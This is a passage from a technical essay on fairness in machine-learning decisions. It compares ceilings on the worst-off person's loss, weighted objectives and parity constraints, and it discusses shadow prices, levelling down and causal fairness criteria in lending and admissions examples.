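The rule is clear, but it ignores benefits inside the threshold, apart from the lowest. If Δ is 3 and the worst-off person has 0, the other two can have anything between 0 and 3 without affecting the score. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can even lower the score. Benefits of (0, 4, 2) score 7, and moving one unit from the second person to the third gives (0, 3, 3), which scores 6. L, by contrast, never gets worse when a transfer narrows a gap in this way. To make the other benefits inside the threshold count, Chen and Hooker maximise a series of functions, one for each person from the worst-off upward, until they reach someone outside the threshold. Transfers between two individuals can still lower the score, but transfers from a whole class of better-off people to a whole class of worse-off people cannot.

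In some problems, the choice among formulas does not change which policy is best. Tu and colleagues require a fairness function to meet four conditions: it never falls when someone gains, it favours equal distributions over unequal ones with the same average, it ignores people's identities, and it equals c when everyone gets c. L meets all four once losses are treated as negative benefits. They then consider systems such as taxi fleets, where a platform assigns work to many drivers over time. If the drivers are identical in every relevant way, the platform can randomise assignments so that each driver's expected earnings equal the average, without reducing the total. The best policy under the plain average, randomised this way, is then also best under every function that meets the four conditions. This result does not extend to the lender, because its applicants differ, and a model that predicts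 well for persons 1 and 2 may predict badly for person 3 however the lender randomises.

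## Theory: when a constraint and an objective choose the same model

Rigobon's claim that a ceiling on the maximum loss assumes an infinite marginal rate of substitution holds only while a model breaks the ceiling, as A does when the ceiling is 3.5. Once the lender has moved to B, which meets the ceiling, the rate is zero. The lender therefore turns down C, even though C would protect person 3 much better and raise the average loss only slightly.

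A lender can set a ceiling without having such odd preferences. It might compare the costs of several ceilings and choose one as a reasonable compromise. Its real rate is then finite, and constrained optimisation can recover it.

### The price of a ceiling

The calculation is easiest with a model that the lender can adjust continuously. Suppose person 3's loss can be any number m between 2.45 and 4, persons 1 and 2 always have equal losses, and the average loss is 6/m. Lowering m helps person 3 and hurts the other two. Because the average falls as m rises, a lender with a ceiling of 3 picks m = 3, which gives losses of (1.5, 1.5, 3).

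If the lender raised the ceiling to 3.01, the average would fall from 2 to about 1.9934, a drop of about two-thirds of the change in the ceiling. This ratio is the *shadow price* of the constraint, also known as its *Lagrange multiplier*. It equals the steepness of the frontier at the chosen point, which is 6/m² here. The lender can now drop the ceiling and minimise the average plus the price times the maximum:

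$$\min_m\ \frac{6}{m}+\frac{2}{3}\,m$$

The derivative is −6/m² + 2/3, which is zero at m = 3, so the objective selects the same model as the ceiling of 3. A ceiling of 2.5 is equivalent to an objective with a weight of 0.96 on the maximum loss, and a ceiling of 3.5 to one with a weight of about 0.49. Each person's loss has a weight of one-third in the average, and person 3's loss gets another two-thirds because it is the maximum. The ceiling of 3 therefore has the same effect as counting person 3 three times as heavily as each of the others.

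Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version. If the objective and the constraint functions are convex and differentiable, and multipliers exist at the constrained solution, that solution also minimises the objective plus each constraint function times its multiplier. The maximum loss is not differentiable where the worst-off person changes, but the lender can replace the single constraint on it with a separate constraint for each person. In a convex problem, finite multipliers exist whenever some model's maximum loss is strictly below the ceiling. A multiplier can be infinite only if the ceiling equals the lowest maximum loss that any model can reach. Rigobon's claim therefore applies to a strict Rawlsian, who insists on that lowest maximum, but not to a designer who sets a looser ceiling.

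How sensitive the average is to the ceiling depends on where the ceiling is. Tightening it from 3 to 2.5 raises the average by 0.4, while loosening it to 3.5 lowers the average by only 0.29. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) derives a similar asymmetry for a classifier under a fairness constraint. Tightening the constraint must worsen the objective a lot when the objective is highly sensitive to it, and loosening the constraint can improve the objective only a little when that sensitivity is low.

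The exchange rate between two objectives can vary far more than this in real data. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) examined the trade-off between engagement and quality in 39,817 YouTube videos. It based engagement on view counts and quality on the estimated chance that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Once quality had 80% of the weight, a further 0.3% gain in quality required giving up 5.2% of engagement, about 190 times as much for each unit of quality. Someone who sets a quality floor without seeing this trade-off curve could end up at either rate.

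### Models that no fixed price selects

The equivalence can fail when the problem is not convex. With the lender's original three models, a ceiling of 3.5 selects B, but no weighted sum of average and maximum loss does. As the weight on the average falls below three-quarters, the choice switches directly from A to C. On a graph of average against maximum loss, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C, where a weighted sum can't select a point.

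Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.6, the solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. Moving the constraint into the objective means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. This function is concave, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x has risen to 1. The solution does have a Lagrange multiplier, 0.75, but this is below 1, so using it as the fixed coefficient c puts the minimum at π/2 instead of at the solution.

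Lotteries can restore the equivalence. Suppose the lender uses A with probability two-thirds and C with probability one-third. The expected losses are (1.5, 1.5, 3.5), which meet the ceiling with an average of 2.17, compared with 2.4 for B. The difference of 0.23 is the *duality gap*, the amount by which the average loss of the best single model that meets the ceiling exceeds the lower bound obtained from multipliers. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* uses such lotteries. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses a classifier given the current multipliers and the other puts a multiplier on the constraint that the classifier violates most. Each move by the first player is ordinary training on an objective, so the method handles constraints by solving a series of objectives, each with fixed multipliers. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*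 (2025) also allows randomised classifiers, which makes the problem linear, and then replaces a hard fairness constraint with a term whose multipliers are fixed.

Even with the right weight, some minimisers of the weighted objective may not solve the constrained problem, as *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) warns. In the lender's case the weight is one-third, and at that weight A, C and every lottery between them score 3.33. The ceiling is therefore needed to choose among them. The lottery it selects also raises a moral difficulty, because it keeps person 3's loss within 3.5 only in expectation. Two times out of three, the lender uses A and person 3 has a loss of 4.

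A nonlinear objective can select B without a lottery, as the tilted objective does at λ = 0.5. The *weighted Chebyshev* method can too. It finds how far each model falls short of the best achievable value on each measure, then picks the model whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. The best average is 2 and the best maximum is 2.5, so the shortfalls in (average, maximum) are (0, 1.5) for A, (0.4, 0.7) for B and (0.5, 0) for C. If the shortfall in the average counts double, the scores are 1.5, 0.8 and 1, so the method selects B. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method for insurance and job-training decisions, balancing equal treatment of groups, equal results for groups, and the decision maker's return. The paper avoids weighted sums because its policies do not form a convex set.

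The lender could also penalise only the part of the maximum that exceeds 3.5. With a coefficient of 1, A scores 2.5, B scores 2.4 and C scores 2.5. The lender would choose B with any coefficient above 0.8, so it does not need to know an exact value. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism, because penalising violations is an established way to solve a constrained problem.

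It is unclear how often weighted sums miss something valuable in practice. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) notes that weighted sums of group losses cover the whole frontier if the losses are strongly convex, a condition that neural networks generally do not meet. But on the Adult income dataset, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that a weighted sum and a method that does not need convexity produced frontiers of similar shape, though the weighted sum needed a more extensive search to cover its frontier. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) suggests a reason. Under mild conditions, there is no duality gap if the designer can choose any function, even when the losses are not convex. A neural network only approximates that freedom, and the remaining gap depends partly on how good the approximation is. The problem with weighted sums is therefore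 most serious for short lists of models and simple model types, and may be small for large networks.

### When the frontier moves

When a ceiling and an objective select the same model, they do so for one particular frontier. Rigobon compares the frontier to a production frontier in economics, which moves outward as capacity grows, and treats a more complex type of model as an increase in capacity. Suppose the lender adopts a better type of model, and the average for any given m falls from 6/m to 3.84/m. One designer keeps the ceiling of 3, while another keeps the objective that was equivalent to it, the average plus two-thirds of the maximum.

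| | Losses | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models, either designer | (1.5, 1.5, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| New models, ceiling of 3 | (0.42, 0.42, 3) | 1.28 | 3 |
| New models, price of two-thirds | (1.2, 1.2, 2.4) | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Under the ceiling, the whole improvement goes to persons 1 and 2, and the worst-off person gets nothing from a much better model. The designer with the objective divides the gain, and both of her measures fall by 20%, though another preference would divide it differently. The trade-off rate implied by the ceiling has dropped from 0.67 to 0.43. If the first designer thought two-thirds was a fair rate for protecting person 3, she should now lower the ceiling to 2.4, which would make the two designs agree again. But nothing in the training procedure would prompt her to do this. This is a better argument for objectives than the one about infinite rates, because it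 applies even to a designer who chose her ceiling carefully.

If the data instead get worse and the average becomes 7.26/m, the ceiling keeps person 3's loss at 3, while the losses of persons 1 and 2 rise to 2.13. The objective lets person 3's loss rise to 3.3 and holds the others at 1.65. Someone who wants a guarantee for the worst-off will prefer the ceiling here, because the objective protects person 3 less when that protection becomes harder to provide.

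If the data get worse and the average exceeds 9/m, no model can meet a ceiling of 3, and the designer has to decide what to give up. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) addresses this problem for limits on the error at each step of a forecast. It relaxes the limits until the marginal improvement in the objective equals the marginal penalty for relaxing them. The designer has to choose that penalty, so she needs a preference after all, but only about how far to exceed the limits.

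### The welfare weights implied by parity

Rewriting a constraint as a weighted term in the objective also shows whom the constraint favours. Rolf and colleagues work this out for demographic parity. A lender that cares only about profit approves every applicant whose expected profit is above zero. Under parity, it has to use a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, accepting some expected losses, and a higher one for the advantaged group, turning away some applicants it expects to be profitable.

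The lender would make the same decisions without a constraint if it added a welfare score to each applicant's profit. In the simplest version, the score is the group's cut-off with the sign reversed. If the cut-offs are −0.22 for the disadvantaged group and 0.03 for the advantaged group, the lender adds 0.22 for each applicant from the disadvantaged group, subtracts 0.03 for each applicant from the other, and approves everyone whose total is above zero. Parity therefore has the same effect as treating approvals in the disadvantaged group as a social benefit and approvals in the advantaged group as a social harm, although few people who support parity would describe their values that way.

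The cut-offs depend on the sizes of the groups. At the best policy under parity, raising both approval rates by the same tiny amount must leave total profit unchanged. The applicants this adds are at the cut-offs, so the cut-offs, weighted by each group's share of the population, must sum to zero. Rolf and colleagues illustrate their result with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, from a population that was 12% black and 88% white. The cut-off for black applicants must therefore be about 7.3 times as far from zero as the one for white applicants, as in the example above. They assume that a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so the lender in the example approves black applicants with at least a 75.6% chance of repaying and white applicants with at least an 80.6% chance.

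If the two groups were the same size, the scores would be equal and opposite. So the implied value of approving a black applicant depends on how many other black applicants there are, which is hard to defend as a judgement about that person. A supporter of parity can reply that she values the equality of the two rates rather than individual approvals, so the scores are only a by-product. A default also hurts the borrower, so a riskier loan may not benefit them.

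Rolf and colleagues also cover approximate parity, in which the lender allows some gap between approval rates. One fixed set of scores reproduces the best policy for every allowed gap, with more weight on welfare as the gap narrows. In this version, only applicants between zero and the strict-parity cut-off have a non-zero score. Someone far below the cut-off scores zero, however disadvantaged, because no version of the constraint would get that person a loan. The scores are not unique. The lender can give everyone in the affected part of the advantaged group a score of −1 and vary the scores in the disadvantaged group, or give everyone in the affected part of the disadvantaged group +1 and vary the scores in the advantaged group. Because several sets of values are consistent with the same parity constraint, nobody can work out the designer's values from the constraint alone.

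### Welfare as a floor

A designer can also state the welfare function explicitly and still use it as a constraint, as Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues do in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. In regression, each person's benefit is the model's prediction minus the true value, plus 1, so a person gains when the model overestimates, say, the salary they deserve. Welfare is the average of these benefits after each is raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Training minimises squared error while keeping welfare at or above a floor τ.

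In one of their examples, a model gives all five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A rule based only on equality would select the first. With α at one-half, welfare is 0.894 for the first model and 0.996 for the second, so a constraint requiring welfare of at least 0.95 rules out the equal model and allows the unequal one.

Heidari and colleagues have a good reason to include accuracy rather than maximise welfare alone. With benefits defined this way, welfare is highest when the model predicts the best possible outcome for everybody, which makes it useless as a predictor. But their regression problem is convex, so if some model exceeds the welfare floor τ, the constraint can be replaced by an objective with the same solution, namely squared error minus a finite weight times welfare. On a fixed dataset, then, choosing τ and choosing the weight are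 two ways of picking a point on the same trade-off curve between squared error and welfare. Heidari and colleagues differ more deeply from Rigobon in what they count as harm. When he uses squared error as the loss, an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size are equally bad for the person, whereas they treat the overestimate as a benefit.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a set of records used to study the prediction of reoffending, and on a dataset of crime rates in American communities. Higher welfare floors reduced both accuracy and inequality between individuals, partly by raising the intercept, a constant that the model adds to every prediction. On the crime data, the model met very high floors mainly in this way. Adding a constant to everyone's prediction cannot narrow the gap between groups' average predictions, so a high welfare floor does not guarantee parity. In COMPAS,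 being male lowered a person's predicted outcome at low floors but raised it at higher ones.

Heidari and colleagues say that τ must be chosen carefully, and in classification no model can meet a floor that is set too high. τ is also hard to interpret, because the quantity it limits is hard to interpret. With α at one-half, for example, a floor of 0.95 is equivalent to giving everyone a benefit of about 0.90, which is not obvious from the number 0.95.

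### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should state it as a constraint. They object to the common practice in deep learning of adding the constrained quantity to the loss with a fixed coefficient. One of their arguments is that some solutions cannot be reached with any coefficient, as in the cosine example. This objection applies to weighted sums, but not to the Chebyshev method or the penalty on violations. The tilted objective can reach B but can miss other models.

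They also argue that coefficients are hard to tune. In one experiment they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more training runs to get within a percentage point of the target. Missing the target did little harm here, since training accuracy was 99.97% even with 25.3% of the connections active.

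The harm was much greater in a second experiment, where a simple classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 coefficients between 0 and 100, none hit the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. Ramirez and colleagues then let the coefficient change during training. It starts at zero, rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model more than satisfies it. The designer sets only how fast it changes. With the same 20 numbers as speeds, 15 of the 20 runs hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. This added about 5% to the computing time in this experiment and under 2% in the digits experiment.

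In the successful runs, the coefficient settled at 1.83, between two of the fixed values they had tried. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed value that works. So their method is in large part an automatic way to find the coefficient. On the cosine problem, the basic version of the method oscillates or gets stuck at one end, and only a version with damped updates finds the solution.

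The tuning argument applies to any objective with an adjustable parameter, such as λ, if the designer already knows what level she wants. A lender that has decided on a maximum of 3.5 should not search through values of λ until one happens to meet it. But the argument does not apply to a designer who has not yet decided and wants to see her options. She needs many training runs to trace the frontier, and would need just as many if she varied a ceiling instead.

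Ramirez and colleagues add that a coefficient means nothing by itself, because the quantities it combines often have different units, and a value that works for one task may fail on another. This criticism is fair when a gap in approval rates is added to a prediction error, but weaker when the coefficient applies to the maximum loss. Average and maximum loss have the same unit, so people can sensibly discuss whether to accept an increase of two-thirds of a unit in average loss for each unit cut from the maximum.

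Of Ramirez and colleagues' arguments, the one about accountability applies most widely, because it holds for every objective, linear or not. A constraint states a level that a model either meets or does not, so outsiders can check it, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty's coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. With a penalty, its developers can accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy. A regulator can check a ceiling of 3.5 by measuring one model's losses, whereas checking that a lender minimised its declared objective requires knowing what other models it could have used.

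That advantage has limits. The lender passes the check with B, and the regulator never learns that C would have cut the maximum by 0.7 with almost no sacrifice. A model can also satisfy a constraint on the training data but violate it on new people. Ramirez and colleagues admit this, but reply that penalties generalise no better.

They accept that a penalty or a multi-objective method may be more appropriate than a constraint for soft preferences, or where fairness is one objective among several. Rigobon's designer is in that position, so the two papers mostly disagree about whether a designer may trade harm to the worst-off against other objectives at all. The designer may also think this trade is acceptable only up to a point. Suppose she regards any loss above 3.5 as unacceptable and would otherwise accept an extra fifth of a unit of average loss for each unit cut from the maximum. The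 ceiling alone selects B, and the preference alone selects A. Together they select C, because the ceiling rules out A and the preference favours C over B.

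## Theory: how equality constraints can leave every group worse off

A ceiling on the highest loss can raise the average loss more than a designer would like, but it never makes her choose a model that is worse for everybody. If one model has lower losses than another for every person, it meets any ceiling that the other meets and has a lower average, so a designer who minimises the average under a ceiling will prefer it. A rule that losses must be equal can exclude the better model because its losses are unequal, and leave her with one that is worse for everybody.

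Suppose the lender has only two models, one with losses of (1, 1, 4) and one with losses of (4.5, 4.5, 4.5). Under a rule requiring equal losses, the lender must use the second. The losses of persons 1 and 2 rise by 3.5 each, and even person 3, whom the rule is meant to help, loses 0.5 more. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. As with the losses of (4, 4, 4) earlier, a penalty on the gap has the same effect if the gap is multiplied by more than five-sixths.

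An egalitarian can answer that equality matters for reasons the losses don't measure. If person 3 gets worse predictions because of her race, she may see that as a violation of her rights or a mark of lower status, and she may think that ending it justifies an extra loss of 0.5. She may also distrust the lender, which drew up the list of models and has an interest in claiming that nothing better exists. If model C, with a loss of 2.5 for everybody, were on the list, the same rule would select it and person 3 would gain 1.5. Forbidding the first model gives the lender a reason to look for C. So the seriousness of the problem depends partly on how often real choices resemble the first pair of models.

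### Tightening a constraint in a support vector machine

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen look for levelling down in a standard type of classifier. They treat a positive classification, such as an approved loan, as a good that everyone wants, and they measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive it.

This lets them compare a classifier with a planner who divides a fixed budget to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each extra unit helps a person less than the one before. At the best division, the planner cannot raise the total by moving a little from one person to another. Each person's weight w, multiplied by the gain m they would get from a little more, must therefore equal the same number k:

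$$w_i m_i = k \quad\text{so}\quad w_i=\frac{k}{m_i}$$

Hu and Chen work backwards from any division that a loss-minimising model produces to the welfare weights it implies. Suppose a model gives two people equal amounts, although a little more would help the first person twice as much as the second. A planner would choose that division only if she gave the first person half as much weight as the second.

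They extend the result to yes-or-no decisions by replacing m with the whole gain from approval, but the formula is then much less informative. If weight times gain is the same for everyone, the planner doesn't care who gets the loans, and the formula gives the same weights whichever applicants the model approved. Many other sets of weights would make her strictly prefer the model's choice.

The reverse step, from a planner's preferred allocation to a classifier, is harder because a given type of model may be unable to produce that allocation. Hu and Chen describe an algorithm that lists every way a straight boundary can divide n people with d recorded features. It takes on the order of d × nᵈ steps, or about 10³¹ for 1,000 people and 10 features, so it is practical only for very small problems.

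Hu and Chen's main results concern the *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between people's group membership and their signed distance from the boundary to at most ε, so a smaller ε makes the constraint stricter. Hu and Chen follow each person's classification as ε changes.

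They first prove that a small enough tightening of the constraint moves the boundary without changing anyone's classification, so the lender's loss rises and neither group gets more loans. Their second result concerns the values of ε at which tightening does change someone's classification, sometimes from approved to rejected. When that happens, the rejected person's group is worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the lender's loss is higher. A designer who always prefers the smaller ε therefore violates the *Pareto principle*, which requires a planner to prefer one option to another whenever everyone affected does. A single rejection of this kind hurts only one group, but both groups lose if at least one member of each is rejected as ε shrinks and nobody replaces them.

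Hu and Chen found cases of this in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint affects the solution only when ε is below about 0.175. Tightening the constraint by lowering ε further tended to raise the share of women classified positively and lower the share of men, but neither share moved steadily. At some points, tightening it reduced both shares. Hu and Chen suggest that someone who puts welfare before parity might prefer an ε of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

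This is fairly weak evidence against the constraint as a whole. In these data, the constraint mainly moved positive classifications from men to women, and 0.045 is still a strict setting. The problem may also arise partly because the constraint limits distances from the boundary and affects approval rates only indirectly. Hu and Chen reply that many other constraints have the same effect, but the ones they cite are also convex substitutes for parity. Their method traces both groups' welfare for every ε in roughly the time it takes to train one support vector machine, so a designer can find and avoid the bad settings.

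Their welfare measure also counts every approval as a benefit, even a loan that ends in default, though they note that the definition can be changed. They accept that a gap between groups is sometimes objectionable in itself, and that closing it can then matter more than how well off the disadvantaged group is. They criticize designers who impose parity without such a reason.

### Causal criteria in college admissions

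In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) reach a much broader result for fairness criteria that refer to causes. Their example is a college that knows each applicant's race and test score and can admit a fixed share of applicants.

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Almost always dominated |
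| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among applicants with the same chosen features who would have the same results if admitted and the same results if rejected | Almost always dominated |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission as if the applicant's race had been different | Almost always dominated |
| Path-specific fairness | As above, but counting only some effects of race, such as the effect of unequal schooling on test scores | Almost always dominated |
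| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated | Can be efficient |

A policy is dominated if the college could adopt another policy that every stakeholder prefers. In the example, stakeholders value each admission by the student's chance of graduating, plus a bonus of zero or more if the student belongs to an underrepresented race. They may disagree about the size of the bonus. More generally, the theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race. It also assumes that applicants' values vary continuously, without large clumps at one value, and that each race can include applicants worth admitting. For three of the criteria, any features used to define similar applicants must take finitely many values. "Almost always" means that exceptions exist but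 are as rare among possible applicant pools as points on a line are among points in a plane.

The proof for counterfactual equalised odds compares the number of conditions with the number of cut-offs. Every efficient policy admits applicants above some cut-off for each race, so two races give two cut-offs to choose. The budget and equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both. Admission rates among applicants who would not graduate can then match only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicant pool breaks the match. The argument does not depend on causes, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each add only one condition to the budget, so a pair of cut-offs can satisfy either.

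Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants, with fewer educational opportunities in the underrepresented group. They set the bonus at a quarter of the value of one graduate and found the best policy under each criterion. In every case, a different policy would have given the college both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group. This was true even for counterfactual predictive parity, which can be efficient in some settings. They prove that it leads to dominated policies when the underrepresented group has the lower average graduation rate and the chances of graduating in each group follow a certain kind of distribution.

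In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to hold a lottery. Under the criterion, the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance as the average of all the people she might have been if her race had been different. That average can equal the highest chance only if all of those people have the highest chance. If a different race could have given her any test score, then everyone of the other race must have the highest chance. Applying the criterion to the remaining applicants gives them that chance too, so the college must ignore test scores entirely. This result depends on how race affects scores. If a change of race shifted every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the criterion with cut-offs 50 points apart, but Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regular effects to be rare.

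"Dominated" is a weaker claim here than it was for the lender. The college has a fixed number of places, so a policy that admits more students of one race admits fewer of the other, and some applicants, and one of the two groups, prefer the dominated policy. The stakeholders all prefer the alternative, but they are assumed to care only about graduates and diversity. They do not include anyone who thinks that race should not affect an applicant's chances, whatever the results. The theorem also concerns only criteria that are met exactly, and the loss it proves could be very small. A college that tolerated a slight difference in rates might avoid the loss altogether.

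Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the constraint and including the preference for diversity in the objective. They acknowledge that the college then has to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people prefer, both of which are difficult.

### When equal errors mean worse predictions for both groups

Whether equality requires levelling down depends largely on the information the algorithm has about each group. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, prove that making predictions worse for both groups for the sake of equality is justified if and only if the inputs are *group-skewed*. A choice is justified, in their sense, if it is best for at least one designer who welcomes any change that lowers both groups' errors and narrows the gap between them. Such designers include utilitarians, Rawlsians and egalitarians. The *fairness–accuracy frontier*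 contains all the justified choices.

Each group has a best algorithm, the one with the lowest possible error for that group. The inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, and *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both algorithms.

The 2024 draft of *Algorithm Design* gives an example with a yes-or-no score that is right for 75% of one group, Red, and two-thirds of the other, Blue. Following the score is best for both groups, and Red has the lower error, so the input is skewed. If the algorithm cannot see which group a person belongs to, it can narrow the gap only by ignoring the score some of the time, which raises Blue's error by two-thirds of a percentage point for every point it adds to Red's. The two errors become equal only when both reach 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

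| Algorithm | Red's error | Blue's error |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 25% | 33% |
| Equal errors, cannot see group | 50% | 50% |
| Equal errors, can see group | 33% | 33% |

An algorithm with access to group membership does much less damage. It follows the score for Blue and adds mistakes about Red to equalise the errors. Liang and colleagues prove that, whenever the inputs reveal group membership, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier. Equalising errors in that case harms the other group without helping the worse-off one.

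Inputs can be balanced when the same fact means different things in different groups. For instance, frequent changes of address might indicate new jobs among people with high incomes but evictions among people with low incomes. An algorithm designed for one group then predicts badly for the other, and some algorithm between the two groups' best ones gives them equal errors. Moving to that algorithm helps one group and hurts the other. No designer in the class would accept an algorithm that made both groups worse off, since some other algorithm would be better for both without widening the gap between their errors.

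This suggests collecting better data, a remedy that neither a constraint nor an objective provides. If a hospital keeps better records on rich patients than on poor ones, its inputs are probably skewed, and better records on poor patients could balance them. The hospital would then have no reason to make everyone's diagnosis worse. Liang and colleagues tested two healthcare datasets and found that one was skewed. In the other, the best algorithm for each group already gave both groups the same error, so equality did not require raising either group's error.

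Sometimes a regulator can restrict the inputs but someone else chooses the algorithm. Liang and colleagues show that, if the inputs are not skewed, banning group identity or another informative input is worse than some less drastic restriction, such as making the input coarser. Their draft applies this reasoning to universities. If admissions officers may consider race, banning test scores completely is a mistake for every designer in the class. If they may not consider race, as is now true in the United States, some designers could reasonably want to exclude the scores.

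Liang and colleagues take no position on whether a designer should accept worse predictions for both groups. Some people do make choices of this kind. In a 2007 experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 31% of subjects preferred more equal payments even when everyone received less.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to estimate the frontier from a sample of people, so that a designer can see where her own algorithm stands. For each combination of inputs, they estimate each group's average loss from a yes and from a no. They then put a weight on each group's error, choose the decision with the lower weighted loss, and average the results over the sample. This gives one point on the edge of the set of achievable errors. Because the set is convex, varying the weights traces the rest of the edge. Reaching the part where both errors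 rise together requires a negative weight on the better-off group, which treats mistakes about its members as a benefit.

Liu and Molinari also construct statistical tests of whether a designer should exclude an input and whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier. A job applicant who challenges a hiring algorithm could use the second test to argue that a less discriminatory alternative exists. They separately estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. The method requires inputs that vary smoothly, so for yes-or-no inputs they suggest adding a little random noise.

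### Efficiency first, then equality

A designer can care about equality and still rule out levelling down. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) propose a planner who first discards every policy that is off the Pareto frontier for the two groups' welfare. She then picks the least unfair of the remaining policies, using whatever measure of unfairness she prefers. She doesn't have to decide in advance how much each group's welfare counts, because choosing the fairest policy determines the weights. She applies any legal fairness requirement at the start, when deciding which policies are available.

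This rule makes efficiency the constraint and equality the objective, which reverses the usual arrangement. Applied to individuals, it picks (1, 1, 4) over (4.5, 4.5, 4.5), but it picks C if C is also available. In the Red and Blue example, following the score is the only policy that passes the first step, so the planner has to accept a gap of about 8 percentage points.

The rule gives efficiency absolute priority, which can have odd results. Suppose two policies give a pair of groups losses of (4, 4) and (4.5, 3.5). Neither is better for both groups, so the planner picks (4, 4) because it is equal. If a third policy with losses of (0, 3.9) becomes available, it is better than (4, 4) for both groups, so she discards (4, 4). She then picks (4.5, 3.5) because its gap is smaller than the new policy's. Adding a policy she doesn't choose has made her switch from an equal policy to an unequal one.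 A designer who gives each policy a fixed score and picks the best would never switch for this reason.

### Which rules can select a dominated model

If an objective's score improves whenever at least one group's loss falls and no group's loss rises, the objective never selects a dominated model, because the dominating model scores better. The average loss and the tilted objective both have this property. The maximum loss has it only in part, because it can stay the same when another group's loss falls, as in the tie between (4, 4, 4) and model A.

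A penalty on inequality can reward harming someone when nobody gains, unless its multiple is small. With three people, the average gives each person's loss a weight of one-third. Adding c times the gap between the highest and lowest losses reduces the weight on the best-off person's loss by c. If c is above one-third, that weight is negative, and the score can improve when the best-off person is harmed and nobody gains. In the Red and Blue example, with groups of equal size, a multiple above one-half leads an algorithm with access to group membership to make avoidable mistakes about Red. An algorithm without that access switches to tossing a coin when the multiple passes 2.5.

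Whether fairness is written into the objective or imposed as a constraint does not by itself determine whether levelling down occurs. A heavy inequality penalty in the objective can make everyone worse off, while a constraint that caps the highest loss cannot if the designer minimises average loss under it. The theorems about parity therefore give no reason to reject a guaranteed minimum for the worst-off.

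All of this assumes that the designer measures losses correctly. Suppose the lender's records understate the harm to person 3, whose true loss under the first model is 6, not the recorded 4. The model with losses of (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) is then better for her, so the first model no longer dominates it. An objective based on the recorded losses would still reject it, while the rule of equal losses would select it.

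## Theory: the argument that fairness belongs in the decision, not in training

Rigobon writes the designer's concern for the worst-off into the formula that training minimises. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues also reject fairness constraints and start from a social welfare function, but they conclude that the designer's values should not affect training at all. In their view, a lender should train the most accurate predictor it can and apply its values only when it decides whom to approve. By that argument, Rigobon's tilted objective would be a mistake because, like a parity constraint, it changes the predictions.

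### Predict first, then select

The argument concerns *screening decisions*, in which an institution uses predictions to select people from a larger pool, as in hiring, lending and college admissions. Each applicant belongs to a group g and has recorded characteristics w, such as education and work history. A planner who acts for society chooses whom to admit so as to maximise

$$\sum_{g,w}\psi_g\,\theta(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w)$$

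Here θ(g, w) is the average outcome of people with those characteristics, t(g, w) is the chance that the planner admits them, P(g, w) is their share of the population, and ψ_g is the welfare weight on group g. Total admissions cannot exceed the number of places. A planner who prefers equity puts a higher weight on a disadvantaged group.

Suppose a college has two places and four applicants, and θ is the chance of graduating. The predictor estimates θ at 0.9 and 0.8 for the applicants in the first group, and at 0.7 and 0.5 for those in the second. If the college values every graduate equally, it admits the applicants with 0.9 and 0.8. If it values a graduate from the second group 1.2 times as much, 0.7 becomes 0.84 and 0.5 becomes 0.6, so it admits the applicants with 0.9 and 0.7.

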